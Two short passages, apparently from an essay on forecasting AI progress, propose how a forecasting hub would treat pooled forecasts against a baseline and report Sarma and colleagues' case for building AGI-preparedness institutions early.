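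A pooled forecast would attract attention before anyone knew how accurate it was. With four rounds a year and three horizons, each team would get 12 scores a year per target, compared with up to 6,240 state-level scores in FluSight's 2022–23 season. The 12 scores would also be closely related, since one unexpectedly capable AI model could affect all of them. In its first year, the hub should therefore publish the separate forecasts and the baseline prominently, and label any pooled forecast as experimental. It could also commit in advance to withdrawing the pooled forecast at any horizon where it repeatedly did worse than the baseline. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub removed longer-range case forecasts from its main ensemble only after they had failed.

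Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives very soon, most of their proposed institutions will come too late. They still recommend building them, because they expect that building unneeded infrastructure would be a much smaller mistake than lacking it when it's needed. Forecasters could start with dated files in a common format and leave weights and a pooling rule for later. The forecasts need to be recorded at the time, because people can't reliably reconstruct what they expected in January 2027 once they know what happened.
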